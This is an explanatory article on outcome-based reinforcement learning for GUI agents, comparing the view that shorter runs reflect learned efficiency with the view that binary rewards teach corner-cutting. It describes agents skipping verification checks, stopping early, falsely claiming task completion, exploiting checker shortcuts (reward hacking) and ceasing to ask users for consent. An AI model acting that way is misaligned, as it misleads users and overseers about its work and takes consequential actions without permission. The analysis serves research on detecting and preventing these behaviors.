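# Unwanted behaviors acquired by GUI agents in outcome-based reinforcement learning

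## How outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a GUI agent

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical user interface. It receives a screenshot, responds with an action such as clicking, swiping or typing, and repeats this with each new screenshot until it ends the task. It can in principle work in any program that a person can operate, including old business software that can't be accessed any other way. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this breadth as the main advantage of GUI agents over agents that type commands.

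Many developers now train GUI agents with outcome-based reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program or another model judges only the end result, not the individual steps, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. A run (also called a "trajectory" or "rollout" in papers) is one complete attempt, from the first screenshot to the final action. A checker is whatever decides whether the run succeeded.

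Outcome-based reinforcement learning has raised GUI agents' success rates, but researchers have also reported or suspected four unwanted changes after training: shorter runs that skip checks, early or false claims of completion, shortcuts that satisfy the checker, and fewer requests for the user's confirmation. Researchers have rarely measured these behaviors directly both before and after training.

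### Imitation comes first

Reinforcement learning only works if the agent succeeds at least some of the time, so developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. For *COMPUTERRL*, a desktop training project at Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected runs from several models on about 8,000 tasks, kept only the runs that passed the checker, and fine-tuned their own model on the roughly 180,000 steps that remained. *PRO-CUA* (2026) describes this method, called filtered behavior cloning, as the prevailing way to train computer-use agents.

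In *Qwen-CUA*, the Qwen Team and XLANG Lab (2026) recorded annotators doing realistic work on personalized desktops, including recovering from errors and verifying the final state. An agent trained to imitate these recordings may thus have some habit of checking its work before reinforcement learning begins. Any later loss of that habit should be measured against the model after imitation rather than the raw model before it.

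When an agent is trained only by imitation, one wrong click can take it to a screen that no demonstration contains, where its next action is more likely to be wrong as well. Hu and colleagues explain that with an error rate of ε per step over a run of H steps, the total error can grow in the worst case with εH² rather than εH. Reinforcement learning lets the agent practice on the screens that its own mistakes produce, but it still depends on a good start. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) removed parts of its training recipe one at a time and found that removing the initial warm-up stage hurt performance most.

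### One task through the cycle

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileGUI-RL*, trained two versions of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL on emulated Android phones, with 436 practice tasks. One example task is to create a 30-minute calendar event for 20:00 the next day, with a given title and description.

At each step the agent receives the instruction, the current screenshot and the history of earlier steps. It writes some brief reasoning and then one action: tap, swipe, type, press a system button, wait, give a text answer, or terminate. The emulator carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. When the agent terminates a run, it chooses a status of "success" or "failure". A run also stops if it reaches the limit of 25 steps.

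A larger vision-language model then judges the run as pass or fail from the instruction and the last few screenshots. The reward formula does not include the status the agent reported. If an event has no description and the judge detects the omission, the run fails whether the agent reported success or honestly reported failure.

The agent attempts each task several times (eight for the smaller model, four for the larger) because the update depends on comparing the attempts.

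### From verdict to update

Training updates the agent based on the advantage, which is the reward of a run or action relative to the expected reward. PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimates the expected reward by training a second network, the critic, to predict from each situation how much reward is still to come. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) instead uses the average reward over a group of runs on the same task. Both usually limit how much a single update can change the probability of an action. Hu and colleagues count PPO and GRPO among the methods used to train most of the strongest GUI agents and note that GRPO can save memory because it trains no critic.

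For run i with reward rᵢ, the GRPO advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + δ)

where r̄ is the mean reward of the group, σ its standard deviation, and δ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the trajectory-level form that Shi and colleagues use, every step of the run receives this same number. The Qwen team likewise gives one shared advantage to all the text that the model generated in a run, reasoning and actions alike.

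Suppose the agent attempts the calendar task four times, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Runs A and B pass. Run C leaves out the description, saves the event and reports success. Run D never finds the field for the end time and honestly reports failure. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so every step in A and B receives +1 and every step in C and D receives −1.

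| Action | Run A (passed) | Run B (passed) | Run C (failed) | Run D (failed) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar, type the title | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Type the description | +1 | +1 | absent | −1 | +1 |
| Set the end time | +1 | +1 | −1 | absent | +1 |
| Save the event | +1 | +1 | −1 | absent | +1 |
| Reopen the saved event to check it | +1 | absent | absent | absent | +1 |
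| Terminate with "success" | +1 | +1 | −1 | absent | +1 |
| Terminate with "failure" | absent | absent | absent | −1 | −1 |

The updates to steps common to all four runs cancel out, and the steps that C or D left out become more likely, as intended. The other rows show less desirable effects. Run A's check earns +1, but so does stopping right after the save in run B. Training penalizes run D's honest report, along with everything else in run D, exactly as much as run C's false one.

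The sums leave out that the model's probabilities depend on the screen and the history. The update therefore makes a report of success less likely after a blank description and more likely after a complete event. Over many runs, the agent can learn to tell these situations apart if it can see the difference. Shi and colleagues note that a difficulty remains when passed and failed runs share steps, because a single reward per run leaves it unclear which steps mattered.

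The size of the advantage depends on how rare success is in the group. If only one run in four passes, its steps receive an advantage of about +1.73, and those of the three failures about −0.58 each. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. The Qwen team therefore tries each task eight times beforehand and keeps only tasks with at least one success and at least one failure. Without such filtering, the agent can learn nothing from a large share of groups. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) studied agents that gather evidence over several turns before they answer, and found that between 18.8% and 53.1% of the groups still contained no winning run after 50 updates.

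Developers use different methods to assign the outcome of a run to its individual steps. Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 to each correctly formatted action that contributes to a successful run and 0 to the rest, then average over all steps in the group, so a long run counts more than a short one. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) propagates the end reward backward through the run. In both designs, the information still comes from the end result. A process reward, by contrast, scores progress or quality during the run. PRO-CUA trains on process rewards because a single wrong click can ruin a whole run.

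### What the checker looks at

Scripts are the most exact kind of checker. OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, has evaluators written for its specific tasks, and *ENVS* (2026) uses them as a pass-or-fail test at the end of a run. Many such scripts read a file or the state of an application. Lai and colleagues had annotators prepare a reference file for many tasks, which the script compares with the agent's file. In one example from their guidelines, the agent must capitalize the first letter of every sentence in a document, and the script passes the result only if those letters have changed and everything else matches the reference. For formatting, the annotator lists the properties to compare, such as font, fill color or alignment, so an error in an unlisted property doesn't affect the reward.

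When the task is a question, such as "How many unread messages are there?", the checker can compare the agent's answer with a stored one, either requiring an exact match or allowing some differences in wording. A match shows that the answer is right, but not how the agent arrived at it.

Models that judge screenshots need no script for each task, so they are useful when developers generate thousands of tasks. They differ in how much of the run they are given. Shi and colleagues give their judge the last few screenshots, while the judge in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* gets only the final one and the instruction. Other judges get the reasoning and screenshots from the whole run. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) identifies two limits of this approach: the decisive evidence can be hard to find in a long record, and some of the relevant state never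 appears in any screenshot. It proposes a checker that also probes the software after the run. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains such a checker to choose what to inspect and when to stop. A trained model that scores whole runs is called an outcome reward model.

A false positive is a failed run that the checker passes. If the judge in the calendar example overlooks the missing description, run C passes along with A and B. The advantages become +0.58 for those three runs and −1.73 for run D, so the update now reinforces leaving out the description.

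### Four behaviors and how to count them

**Skipped checks.** A verification step is an action taken only to confirm that earlier actions worked, such as reopening a saved file, scrolling back to a form field, or reloading a page. An observer would count these steps in each run on the same set of tasks, along with the total number of steps. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) treats checking as a behavior to train directly and observes that most reinforcement learning for GUI agents instead optimizes task success or the correctness of single steps. The count is a lower bound on how much an agent checks, because every action returns a new screenshot and the agent can check some results just by looking at it.

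Run length alone cannot replace this count, because a run also becomes shorter when the agent drops useless clicks. Run length also depends on the interface. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of long workflows, Qwen-CUA averaged 218.9 turns per task and GPT-5.5 averaged 83.5, but only GPT-5.5 could take several actions in one turn. On another benchmark, access to a command line cut Qwen-CUA's average from 63.6 turns to 49.1 with no further training. Its score also fell, from 58.7 to 55.1, which the Qwen team attributes to poor choices about when to switch tools.

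**Early stops and false claims.** Premature termination means that the agent ends the run before the task is done, regardless of what it reports. A false completion claim means that the agent reports the task as done when it is not. The two can occur together, but run D stopped early and reported this truthfully. An observer can count either one by comparing the final action in the log with an independent check of the end state.

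Training also changes how often the agent fails, so the choice of denominator can affect whether false success claims appear to rise or fall. Suppose an agent fails 50 tasks before training and falsely claims success on 20 of them, then fails 30 after training and falsely claims success on 18. The number of false claims has dropped, but the share of failures with a false claim has risen from 40% to 60%.

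An early stop is harmless when it is justified, for instance when the app the task requires is missing. Prompts can also cause early stops. Lai and colleagues instruct their agent to exit immediately once the task is complete, and to report failure and exit, without repeating actions, if it cannot complete the task.

**Environment shortcuts** are routes that make the checker pass without doing the task as the user meant it. They are a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a gap between the reward and the intended task. To find them, an observer has to inspect how each passed run reached its end state, because the checker's log alone doesn't show this. Lai and colleagues warned their annotators about the simplest flaw that allows this, a check that passes even though nothing in the file has changed. A keyboard shortcut or direct menu command that produces the same correct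 result doesn't count as an environment shortcut, because it is only a better way to do the task.

Confirmation recall is the share of actions requiring the user's consent for which the agent asks first. These can include purchases, deletions and sent messages. An observer marks the actions that require consent, then counts how many the agent asked about beforehand. If it asked before seven of ten, its recall is 70%. A fall in the total number of questions is only weak evidence that the agent is skipping necessary confirmations, since it may have dropped only needless ones.

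Requests for missing information are a separate case from requests for consent. The Qwen team trains on tasks in which a simulated user holds a necessary fact and reveals it only when asked. The reward still depends on the final state, so a question is rewarded only if it leads to the correct result. A request for consent supplies no missing fact and may not help produce that result.

### Four designs of evidence

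Only two kinds of study give direct evidence of what training caused: those that compare one model before and after training, and those that compare models trained the same way except for the reward.

Comparing an agent before and after a training stage isolates the effect of that stage, as long as the tasks, prompt, step limit and checker stay the same. Lai and colleagues report that one model's success rate on OSWorld was 15.2% before training, 31.9% after imitation and 42.0% after the first phase of reinforcement learning. The last gain, of 10.1 points, is due to reinforcement learning; a comparison with the untrained model would have included the effect of imitation. Shi and colleagues show the calendar task before and after training. The agent left out the description and the end time before training and included them afterwards, but this is a single case. Even a large comparison of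 this type can't show which part of the training caused the change, since the agent was given new tasks as well as a new reward.

Experiments that change only the reward show that it affects performance. Shi and colleagues' full reward gives more points for short successes and subtracts points for failures, especially early ones. Replacing it with a plain reward of 1 or 0 lowered success on the AndroidWorld phone benchmark from 30.0% to 23.5% for the smaller model and from 44.8% to 35.5% for the larger. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, removing a penalty for badly formatted actions raised the pass rate on one benchmark but barely changed the mean score (69.89 against 69.45), because more tasks ended just above the pass mark. The published comparisons cover only scores, so they do not show whether the agents checked less or claimed more.

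Comparisons between different released models are much easier to obtain but are much weaker evidence, because the models differ in size, data, prompts and interface, and any of these could cause a difference in behavior. The same problem can arise within one product line. The Qwen team changed the demonstrations and the practice tasks between successive versions of its agent, and warns readers not to treat the resulting curve as a controlled experiment.

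Shi and colleagues write that agents with sparse rewards often learn to "give up" early on hard tasks, and they added their penalty for early failures to discourage this. Their remark is a reason to look for the behavior, because it shows that experienced developers considered it worth countering. But they don't report how often it happened, so the remark isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

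## The view that shorter runs are learned efficiency

Several development teams see the changes that follow reinforcement learning as mostly improvements. They argue that an agent takes fewer steps because it has learned how the software works and no longer needs to explore. ByteDance's research group Seed made the fullest case for this view in *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes how it trained an agent for computers, phones and browsers.

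Taking fewer steps would help because GUI agents are slow. UI-TARS-2 took 4.0 seconds per step on average, or 2.5 after the team compressed the model. Training is slow too. Hu and colleagues estimate that a single live environment usually runs at most a few steps per second, and often less than one.

### How ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2

The team began with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, the latest version of the model proposed actions, and an annotator accepted one or supplied a better one. The demonstrations therefore covered the screens that the model tended to reach.

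The team then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, using PPO, which gave higher and steadier rewards than GRPO in their trials. In browsing tasks, the agent had to answer a question using only what it could see on web pages. One question describes a band by its members' home towns and an early name change, and asks which record label signed it. GPT-4o judged whether the agent's answer matched a reference answer.

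The general web tasks covered 690 websites and had neither a script nor a reference answer. For these tasks, UI-TARS-2 itself served as the outcome reward model. It scored each run's success from the full text history and the last five screenshots. The team had trained it for this role with annotated examples and a separate round of reinforcement learning.

The team repeated the cycle several times, and good runs from one cycle became demonstrations for the next. The supervised model in the final comparison had therefore already imitated agents shaped by earlier reinforcement learning. If those earlier rounds weakened a habit such as reopening a saved file, the baseline already included part of that decline.

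### Higher scores with shorter runs

*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* compares the supervised model with the model after reinforcement learning on three benchmarks. The last column converts the gains into tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Supervised model | After reinforcement learning | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 369 | 43.0% | 47.5% | about 17 |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 116 | 64.6% | 73.3% | about 10 |
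| Online-Mind2Web (browser) | 300 | 83.7% | 88.2% | about 14 |

During training, the agent gradually took fewer steps per run on general web tasks while its rewards rose. It also wrote shorter reasoning before each action, on both browsing and general web tasks. The team attributes these changes to the agent internalizing knowledge about the tasks and so exploring less. On this explanation, once the agent could predict the right click, reasoning for longer no longer increased its reward.

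The team's training on games gives this explanation some support. The games became harder in stages, and the agent's reasoning grew longer at each new level, then shorter as the level became familiar. If training had simply taught the agent to write less, its reasoning should not have grown again. The agent also did not settle into one fixed routine on GUI tasks, since entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its choices, often rose during training.

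The benchmark gains are the best evidence that the agent learned real skills. Most of the training tasks were in a browser, yet scores also rose on desktop and phone tasks. OSWorld used scripts to judge success, so an agent that had only learned to get high scores from its own reward model would have been unlikely to improve there.

But the scores don't show whether the agent checked its work less or made more false claims. After training, it still failed more than half of the OSWorld tasks.

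### What a larger step budget can show

A step budget is the maximum number of steps an agent may take in a run. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists 15, 50 and 100 steps as the standard settings for OSWorld. The UI-TARS-2 team raised the budget at test time and found that the agent's OSWorld score kept rising. The team concluded that training had not limited the agent to short runs and that it could still use extra steps when a task required them.

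The step budget can greatly affect an agent's score. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks perfectly within 100 steps, 59.5% within 150 and 76.5% within 200. Its low score at 100 steps was therefore partly due to the limit rather than its ability.

A rising curve is much weaker evidence about agents that stop too early, because a larger budget changes only runs that would otherwise hit the limit. An agent that ends a run at step 12 with half the task undone gets the same result with a budget of 15, 50 or 100 steps.

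*Gym-Anything* (2026) shows that an agent can benefit from a larger budget and still stop too early. On its set of long tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed 2.0% with a budget of 50 steps and 11.5% with 2,000. When the researchers added a second model that audited the run and pointed out missed subtasks, the pass rate rose to 14.0% with the same 2,000-step limit. They infer that the auditor probably helped when the agent had stopped too early.

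*MyPCBench* (2026) plots, for each number of steps, the share of 184 tasks that the agent completed perfectly within that many steps. A curve of this kind can never fall, so only its steepness and the point where it flattens are informative. Determining whether reinforcement learning preserved UI-TARS-2's ability to use extra steps would require comparing its curve with that of the supervised model.

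### The search for reward hacking

Higher rewards could also mean that the agent found ways to satisfy its judges without doing the tasks. The UI-TARS-2 team inspected rewards by hand and reported no substantial signs of this. The strength of that evidence depends on how many runs the team inspected and whether it looked for skipped checks as well as obvious tricks.

The team also tested the reward model on 300 human-labeled runs, where it reached an F1 score of 83.8. F1 combines precision (the share of passed runs that really succeeded) with recall (the share of successful runs that the model passed). Correctly rejected runs don't enter the calculation, so models with the same F1 can have very different false positive rates. The team describes its reward model's false positive rate as relatively high.

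It nevertheless argues that such a judge is good enough for training, because a failed run often contains many correct steps. If the agent fills in nine fields of a form correctly and the tenth incorrectly, and the judge passes the run, training reinforces nine good steps and one bad one. The team thinks the good steps outweigh the bad.

Learned efficiency plausibly explains why scores rose, but it is less reassuring about how runs end. In the form example, training also reinforces the agent's decision to stop without rereading the tenth field, and its report of success afterward. The many correct steps earlier in the run do not offset this, because reinforcing them improves how the agent fills in fields but does not teach it when to stop.

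The judge could also easily miss such endings. The judge and the agent were versions of the same model, so both might misread a screen in the same way. The judge received the agent's own account of every step but only five screenshots, so it could not check most of that account in a long run. *OSReward* (2026) tested a wide range of judges on human-labeled runs across four platforms. The judges' most common error was accepting incomplete tasks as successes, because they relied more on the agent's text than on the screen.

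### Which steps disappeared

*My FAULT* (2026), which studied agents trained on tasks including the simulated household environment ALFWorld, points out that average run length can fall because successful runs get shorter or because successes replace failures that ran to the step limit. Suppose every successful run takes 12 steps and every failed run reaches a limit of 30. If the success rate rises from 50% to 70%, the average drops from 21 steps to 17.4, even though successful runs are no shorter. This could explain some of the decline for UI-TARS-2, since its rewards rose at the same time.

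Average length can also be low because an agent leaves part of the task undone. *AgentProg* (2025) compared several phone agents on multi-part tasks. Mobile-Agent-v3 averaged only 34.0 steps, while UI-TARS, an earlier model in ByteDance's series, averaged 227.0. The researchers attribute the low figure to forgotten subtasks, which led Mobile-Agent-v3 to stop too early. This compares different released agents, but it shows that a very short run can be a symptom of failure.

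*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* mentions length penalties in certain scenarios, intended to discourage both premature stopping and endless runs. If these applied to the general web tasks, part of the decline in run length may be a response to the penalty and not a sign that the agent knew the software better. The team also notes that agents often learn to prolong their runs when they have a larger step budget, and recommends including the budget in the reward to prevent this.

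Researchers have more often identified which steps changed in agents that search the web or write code without a graphical interface, and their results differ widely:

- In *LiteResearcher* (2026), a search agent's average run fell from about 30 turns to about 24 during reinforcement learning. The researchers traced this to the agent no longer repeating futile actions, which is just what the efficiency view predicts.
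- In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a coding agent trained with GRPO executed tests 2.87 times per run early in its first pass through the training data and 1.58 times early in its second, a drop of 45%. The figures come from a single training run, and the study does not claim to know the cause.
- In *LEGO-RL* (2026), checking increased. The share of runs in which a coding agent read back a file that it had edited rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and the share in which it ran the test suite rose from 85.0% to 93.6%.

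Whether training lengthens or shortens runs can even depend on the task. *CodeMidas* (2026) trained a coding agent whose average run grew from 37.3 to 50.1 turns when it fixed reported problems in existing software, but shrank from 155.1 to 122.8 when it wrote whole programs. Coding agents can often check their work by running a test, which many GUI tasks don't offer, so these figures don't transfer directly to GUI agents. They do rule out the assumptions that reinforcement learning always removes checks and that it removes only waste.

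### GUI agents trained in 2026

Scores also rose in later GUI projects. In *Qwen-CUA*, reinforcement learning raised the score on held-out tasks from 0.734 to 0.770 at the best checkpoint. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a Shanghai company, reports gains on desktop and web tasks at all three of its model sizes after supervised training and reinforcement learning.

Three other projects measured run length, and runs became shorter in all three. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) compared lengths only on tasks where all its models had the same outcome, so a change in the success rate could not distort the result. On tasks that all the models completed, the base model took 19.84 steps on average, a model trained with an existing outcome-based method, REAL, took 9.13, and one trained to prefer shorter runs took 8.19. Successful runs can therefore become much shorter, but the drop is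 measured from the base model, so it may include the effect of earlier training.

*From Tapping to Hopping* (2026) measured run length after each stage of training. It trained a phone agent that could either tap through an app or use deeplinks, which open a particular screen directly. Imitation and the new deeplinks together reduced the average run from 32.9 steps to 22.5. Reinforcement learning then reduced it to 20.9, while success rose from 57.8% to 60.1%. The additional successes are too few to explain this second drop, since failed runs would have to be about 70 steps longer than successful ones. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to use the deeplinks better. However, most of the shortening came before reinforcement learning.

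*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what changed inside the runs. Scripts, rather than a model, judged the runs. After imitation learning, the agent issued about one action per turn. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 1.4 and 1.9, and runs became 33–45% shorter with no loss in task performance.

If run length here means the number of turns, the agent took about as many actions as before but grouped them into fewer turns. At 1.4 actions per turn and 67% as many turns, the total is about 94% of the original. At 1.9 actions per turn and 55% as many turns, it is about 105%.

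Wang and colleagues also examined which actions the agent combined in its runs. It combined predictable sequences, such as opening the File menu, choosing Export and then choosing PDF. It did not combine actions when it needed to see a result first, such as a network response or a dialog that required a visual check. This is the most direct evidence from GUI agents for the efficiency view, because it concerns which steps changed and not just how many.

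Grouping actions still has a drawback, because the agent commits to the later actions before it sees the results of the earlier ones and so loses some chances to notice a mistake. Whether this matters depends on how well the agent recognizes which sequences are safe to group, and Wang and colleagues describe its understanding of this as coarse.

They attribute the grouping to the step budget. Their reward did not include a bonus for short runs, but runs that finished within the limit tended to earn more than runs that timed out, so training favored runs that used fewer turns. This pressure applies to every kind of step, since reopening a saved file to check it uses up a turn just as a useless click does.

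## The view that rewarding only the outcome teaches agents to cut corners

A second view is that the unwanted behaviors come from the form of the reward, combined with the pressure to save turns. An outcome reward depends only on the end state that the checker scores, so even when the checker makes no errors, the agent loses no reward by cutting corners on anything else.

Even a checker that makes no errors tests only what its developers specified. If the task is to delete an old file and a script tests only whether that file is gone, the script also passes an agent that deleted the neighboring file. Hu and colleagues similarly caution that rewards computed from observable evidence, such as the state of a form, are easier to audit than people's preference ratings, but developers can't assume that they are complete.

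Researchers who want to replace outcome rewards usually have a narrower complaint. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, object that a single pass or fail for a long run doesn't show the agent when it came close to succeeding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProgRM*, object that outcome rewards penalize useful steps in runs that later fail. Both groups mainly want higher success rates. The stronger claim, that outcome rewards teach agents to skip checks, misreport failures and stop asking for consent, is inferred from how the reward is calculated.

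### Checks that protect nothing scored

A checkout page might have a box, ticked by default, that adds a paid subscription. The checker tests only whether the order contains the right item. An agent that scrolls back through the form before paying may notice the box and untick it. This helps the user, but the reward is 1 whether or not the agent unticks the box.

If nothing else affected the reward, training would favor neither the careful agent nor the hasty one. But any of three common features makes the check a loss:

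- **A step limit.** Zheng and colleagues stop every run at 20 steps. A task that takes 19 steps then leaves no room for a two-step check, and an agent that makes the check anyway earns 0 instead of 1.
- **A length bonus.** Shi and colleagues' extra points for short successes are an example.
- **A discount.** Many reinforcement learning methods multiply a reward received at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, note that maximizing the discounted reward is the same as maximizing the success rate only when γ is exactly 1. With γ = 0.99, success at step 12 is worth 0.886 and success at step 13 is worth 0.878, so a one-step check costs about 1% of the reward.

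These costs are small, but for a check that protects only unscored things there is no gain to set against them.

### Honest reports of failure

As runs C and D of the calendar example showed, when the reward is either 1 or 0, an honest admission of failure scores no higher than a false claim of success.

Despite the equal rewards, training affects reports of success and failure differently. Unless some training tasks are impossible, a report of failure occurs only in failed runs, so its advantage is never positive. A report of success also occurs in passed runs, where training reinforces it. If the agent can't tell from the screen whether it has finished, this can also make it more likely to claim success in failed runs.

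The incentive is stronger when the task is to answer a question. An agent with a 5% chance of guessing the right answer earns an average reward of 0.05 by guessing and 0 by admitting that it found nothing. Shi and colleagues added a penalty to stop agents from giving up, which further lowers the reward for an early admission.

Developers could remove this incentive without scoring individual steps. Suppose a true claim of success earns 1, a false one earns −c, and any report of failure earns 0. An agent that has completed the task with probability p then earns, on average,

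p − c(1 − p)

by claiming success. This is greater than 0 only if p > c / (1 + c). With c = 1, the agent should claim success only when it is more than 50% likely to have finished, and with c = 3 only above 75%. With c = 0, which is the ordinary binary reward, a claim of success never does worse than an admission. This part of the case is therefore an objection to having only two reward values, and it doesn't count against outcome rewards in general.

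### Pauses that nobody answers

Training environments often have no user. If the agent stops to ask whether it may send a message, nobody replies, the message isn't sent, and the run gets a reward of 0.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 60% of the runs in which it proceeds without asking, and it pauses to ask in 10% of all runs. The mean reward is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, here 0.54, from each run's reward before dividing by the standard deviation. A run that pauses to ask the user earns 0, so its advantage before the division is −0.54. Runs that don't pause earn 0.6 on average, so their average advantage is +0.06. The update therefore makes pausing less likely, even when the user would have wanted to be asked.

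The penalty grows as the agent improves. If it succeeds in 90% of the runs in which it proceeds, the mean reward is 0.81, so a pause has an advantage of −0.81. The average push against pausing also depends on how often the agent pauses. For a simple choice between pausing and proceeding, it is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of a pause. With the original 60% success rate, the push is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.054 when the agent pauses in 10% of runs, but only about 0.006 when it pauses in 1%. Training can therefore make pauses rare quickly but take a long time to eliminate them.

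Adding a simulated user who always approves would remove most of the penalty for asking, since the agent could then continue. Asking would still use up a turn without earning extra reward, as would checking for the unwanted subscription. To make asking worthwhile, the checker would have to fail runs in which the agent sent the message without permission. This calculation predicts the direction of the effect, but only measured confirmation rates can show its size.

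### Which checks should survive

Even on this view, training reinforces an agent's checks when they catch errors that the grader would penalize, because catching those errors raises the success rate.

Let s be the success rate without a one-step check, and e the additional share of runs that the check rescues. Ignoring the steps needed for repairs, the check increases the discounted reward if

(s + e)γ > s, or e > s(1 − γ) / γ

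With a success rate of 80% and γ = 0.99, the check increases the expected discounted reward if it turns more than about 8 runs in 1,000 from failures into successes. Reopening a calendar event to look for a missing description could easily fix that many runs, because the description affects whether a run passes. If the checker ignores changes to other events, looking for those changes would not increase the reward.

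If this view is right, agents will therefore stop making some checks but not others, depending on what each checker tests. For example, Lai and colleagues' capitalization script gives their agent a reason to look over the rest of the document, but not the other files in the folder.

The findings from coding agents fit this only in part. In *LEGO-RL*, agents read back edited files and ran tests more often after training, as one would expect if these checks caught errors that would have lost them reward. The 45% drop in test runs in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* is harder to explain, since a coding agent usually loses its reward when tests fail. The agent may have made fewer errors, so that testing rescued fewer runs and e fell below the threshold. But that would also be expected under the efficiency view. The two views lead to clearly different predictions only for checks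 on things the reward doesn't score.

Learning or skipping one check may also affect others. An agent that reopens an event to check its description may notice an unwanted guest on the same screen, so checking something that is scored can also catch errors in things that are not. Conversely, an agent that learns to skip pointless checks in training may also skip useful ones elsewhere. An experiment could separate these effects by training two copies of the same model, one with a checker that inspects neighboring files and one with a checker that does not, and then counting how often each agent looks at those files.

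### Rewarding progress during the run

People who blame the form of the reward generally favor process rewards. Zhang and colleagues built one from estimates of progress. Their model, ProgRM, estimates after each step what fraction of the task is complete, and the reward for a step is the increase in that estimate:

rₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

To train the estimator without human labels, they collected successful runs of each task, grouped similar ones, and extracted the longest sequence of actions that the runs in each group shared, which they call a recipe. If a recipe has five actions and a run has matched the first three, its progress is 60%. Actions outside the recipe don't change the progress.

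They tested the method on 150 tasks in the WikiHow phone app, such as finding an article and bookmarking it. The agent solved 56.00% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 58.67% after further training with an outcome reward model. With ProgRM, it solved 59.33% when the progress labels came from recipes and 62.00% when they came from milestones built into the benchmark. That is one and five more tasks than with the outcome reward model, so chance could explain either difference. Longer training with the built-in milestones raised the success rate to 67.33%.

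The comparison changed the accuracy of the judge as well as the form of the reward. The outcome reward model wrongly passed 22.00% of all runs, more than half of the runs that failed. The two versions of ProgRM wrongly passed 7.33% and 1.33%. ProgRM's advantage may therefore come partly from fewer false positives.

Zheng and colleagues' test of ADMIRE (Adaptive Milestone Reward) was cleaner because rules, rather than a trained model, decided which runs passed. In ADMIRE, GPT-4o reads a successful run and writes a short list of milestones, such as clicking the search button. When the agent finds a better route, GPT-4o revises the list. A small language model compares a description of each action with the next milestone and counts a match if their similarity is above 0.75.

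In a passed run, the method gives extra reward only to steps that match a milestone. In a failed run, it gives every step a reward of k/K, where k is the number of milestones reached and K is the total, plus a bonus for steps that match a milestone. The method keeps the outcome reward and adds the milestone reward with a weight that starts at 0.3 and slowly shrinks during training.

Zheng and colleagues compared this with a plain outcome reward and with a process reward in which GPT-4o scored every step. They trained the agents on AndroidWorld and used MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 small interface tasks, to test whether the skills carried over. The table gives success rates in percent for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

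| Training | AndroidWorld, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.1 | 32.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 |
| Outcome reward | 26.7 | 39.7 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o scores each step | 27.5 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| ADMIRE | 31.0 | 44.0 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

ADMIRE did best in all four columns. The outcome reward made the larger model worse on tasks it had not trained on, so a higher score in training does not guarantee better behavior elsewhere. On the hardest AndroidWorld tasks, the larger model's success rate also fell from 14.3% (3 of 21 tasks) to 9.5% (2 tasks) with the outcome reward, and rose to 19.0% (4 tasks) with ADMIRE. These counts are too small to support a strong conclusion.

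Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of ADMIRE one at a time. Removing the partial credit for failed runs reduced performance the most. This supports the complaint that outcome rewards waste the correct steps an agent takes before it fails.

### What progress rewards leave unprotected

These experiments show that the form of the reward affects how well agents learn to complete tasks, but not that process rewards preserve the behaviors agents can lose under outcome rewards. The two designs give reasons to doubt that process rewards do this.

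In the calendar example, runs A and B both passed, but only run A reopened the saved event. The longest sequence that the two runs share therefore leaves out the reopening. A recipe made from these runs would assign no progress to this check, and ProgRM would learn to give it no reward. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to discount "hollow" steps, meaning exploratory or useless actions, but it also discounts a check that some successful runs skip.

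ADMIRE can even discourage the check. Suppose every run in a group passes. An ordinary outcome reward would give every step an advantage of zero. With ADMIRE, a milestone step with a similarity of 0.8 earns 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24, and every other step earns 1. If four steps in ten match a milestone, the mean is 1.096 and the standard deviation is about 0.118. Milestone steps then have an advantage of +1.22, and all other steps have an advantage of −0.82. If no milestone mentions reopening the event, the update makes the agent less likely to reopen it.

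This follows from Zheng and colleagues' aim of filtering out nonessential steps so that the agent learns the most efficient path. GPT-4o could include a check among the milestones, but it revises the list when a better route appears, so it might remove the check once the agent succeeds without it.

In a failed run that reached three of four milestones, ADMIRE gives the final step the same base reward whether the agent admits failure or claims success. An unanswered request for consent doesn't count as progress under either method. Process rewards protect only the behaviors their designers choose to score, so checks, honest reports and requests for consent would each need to be scored.

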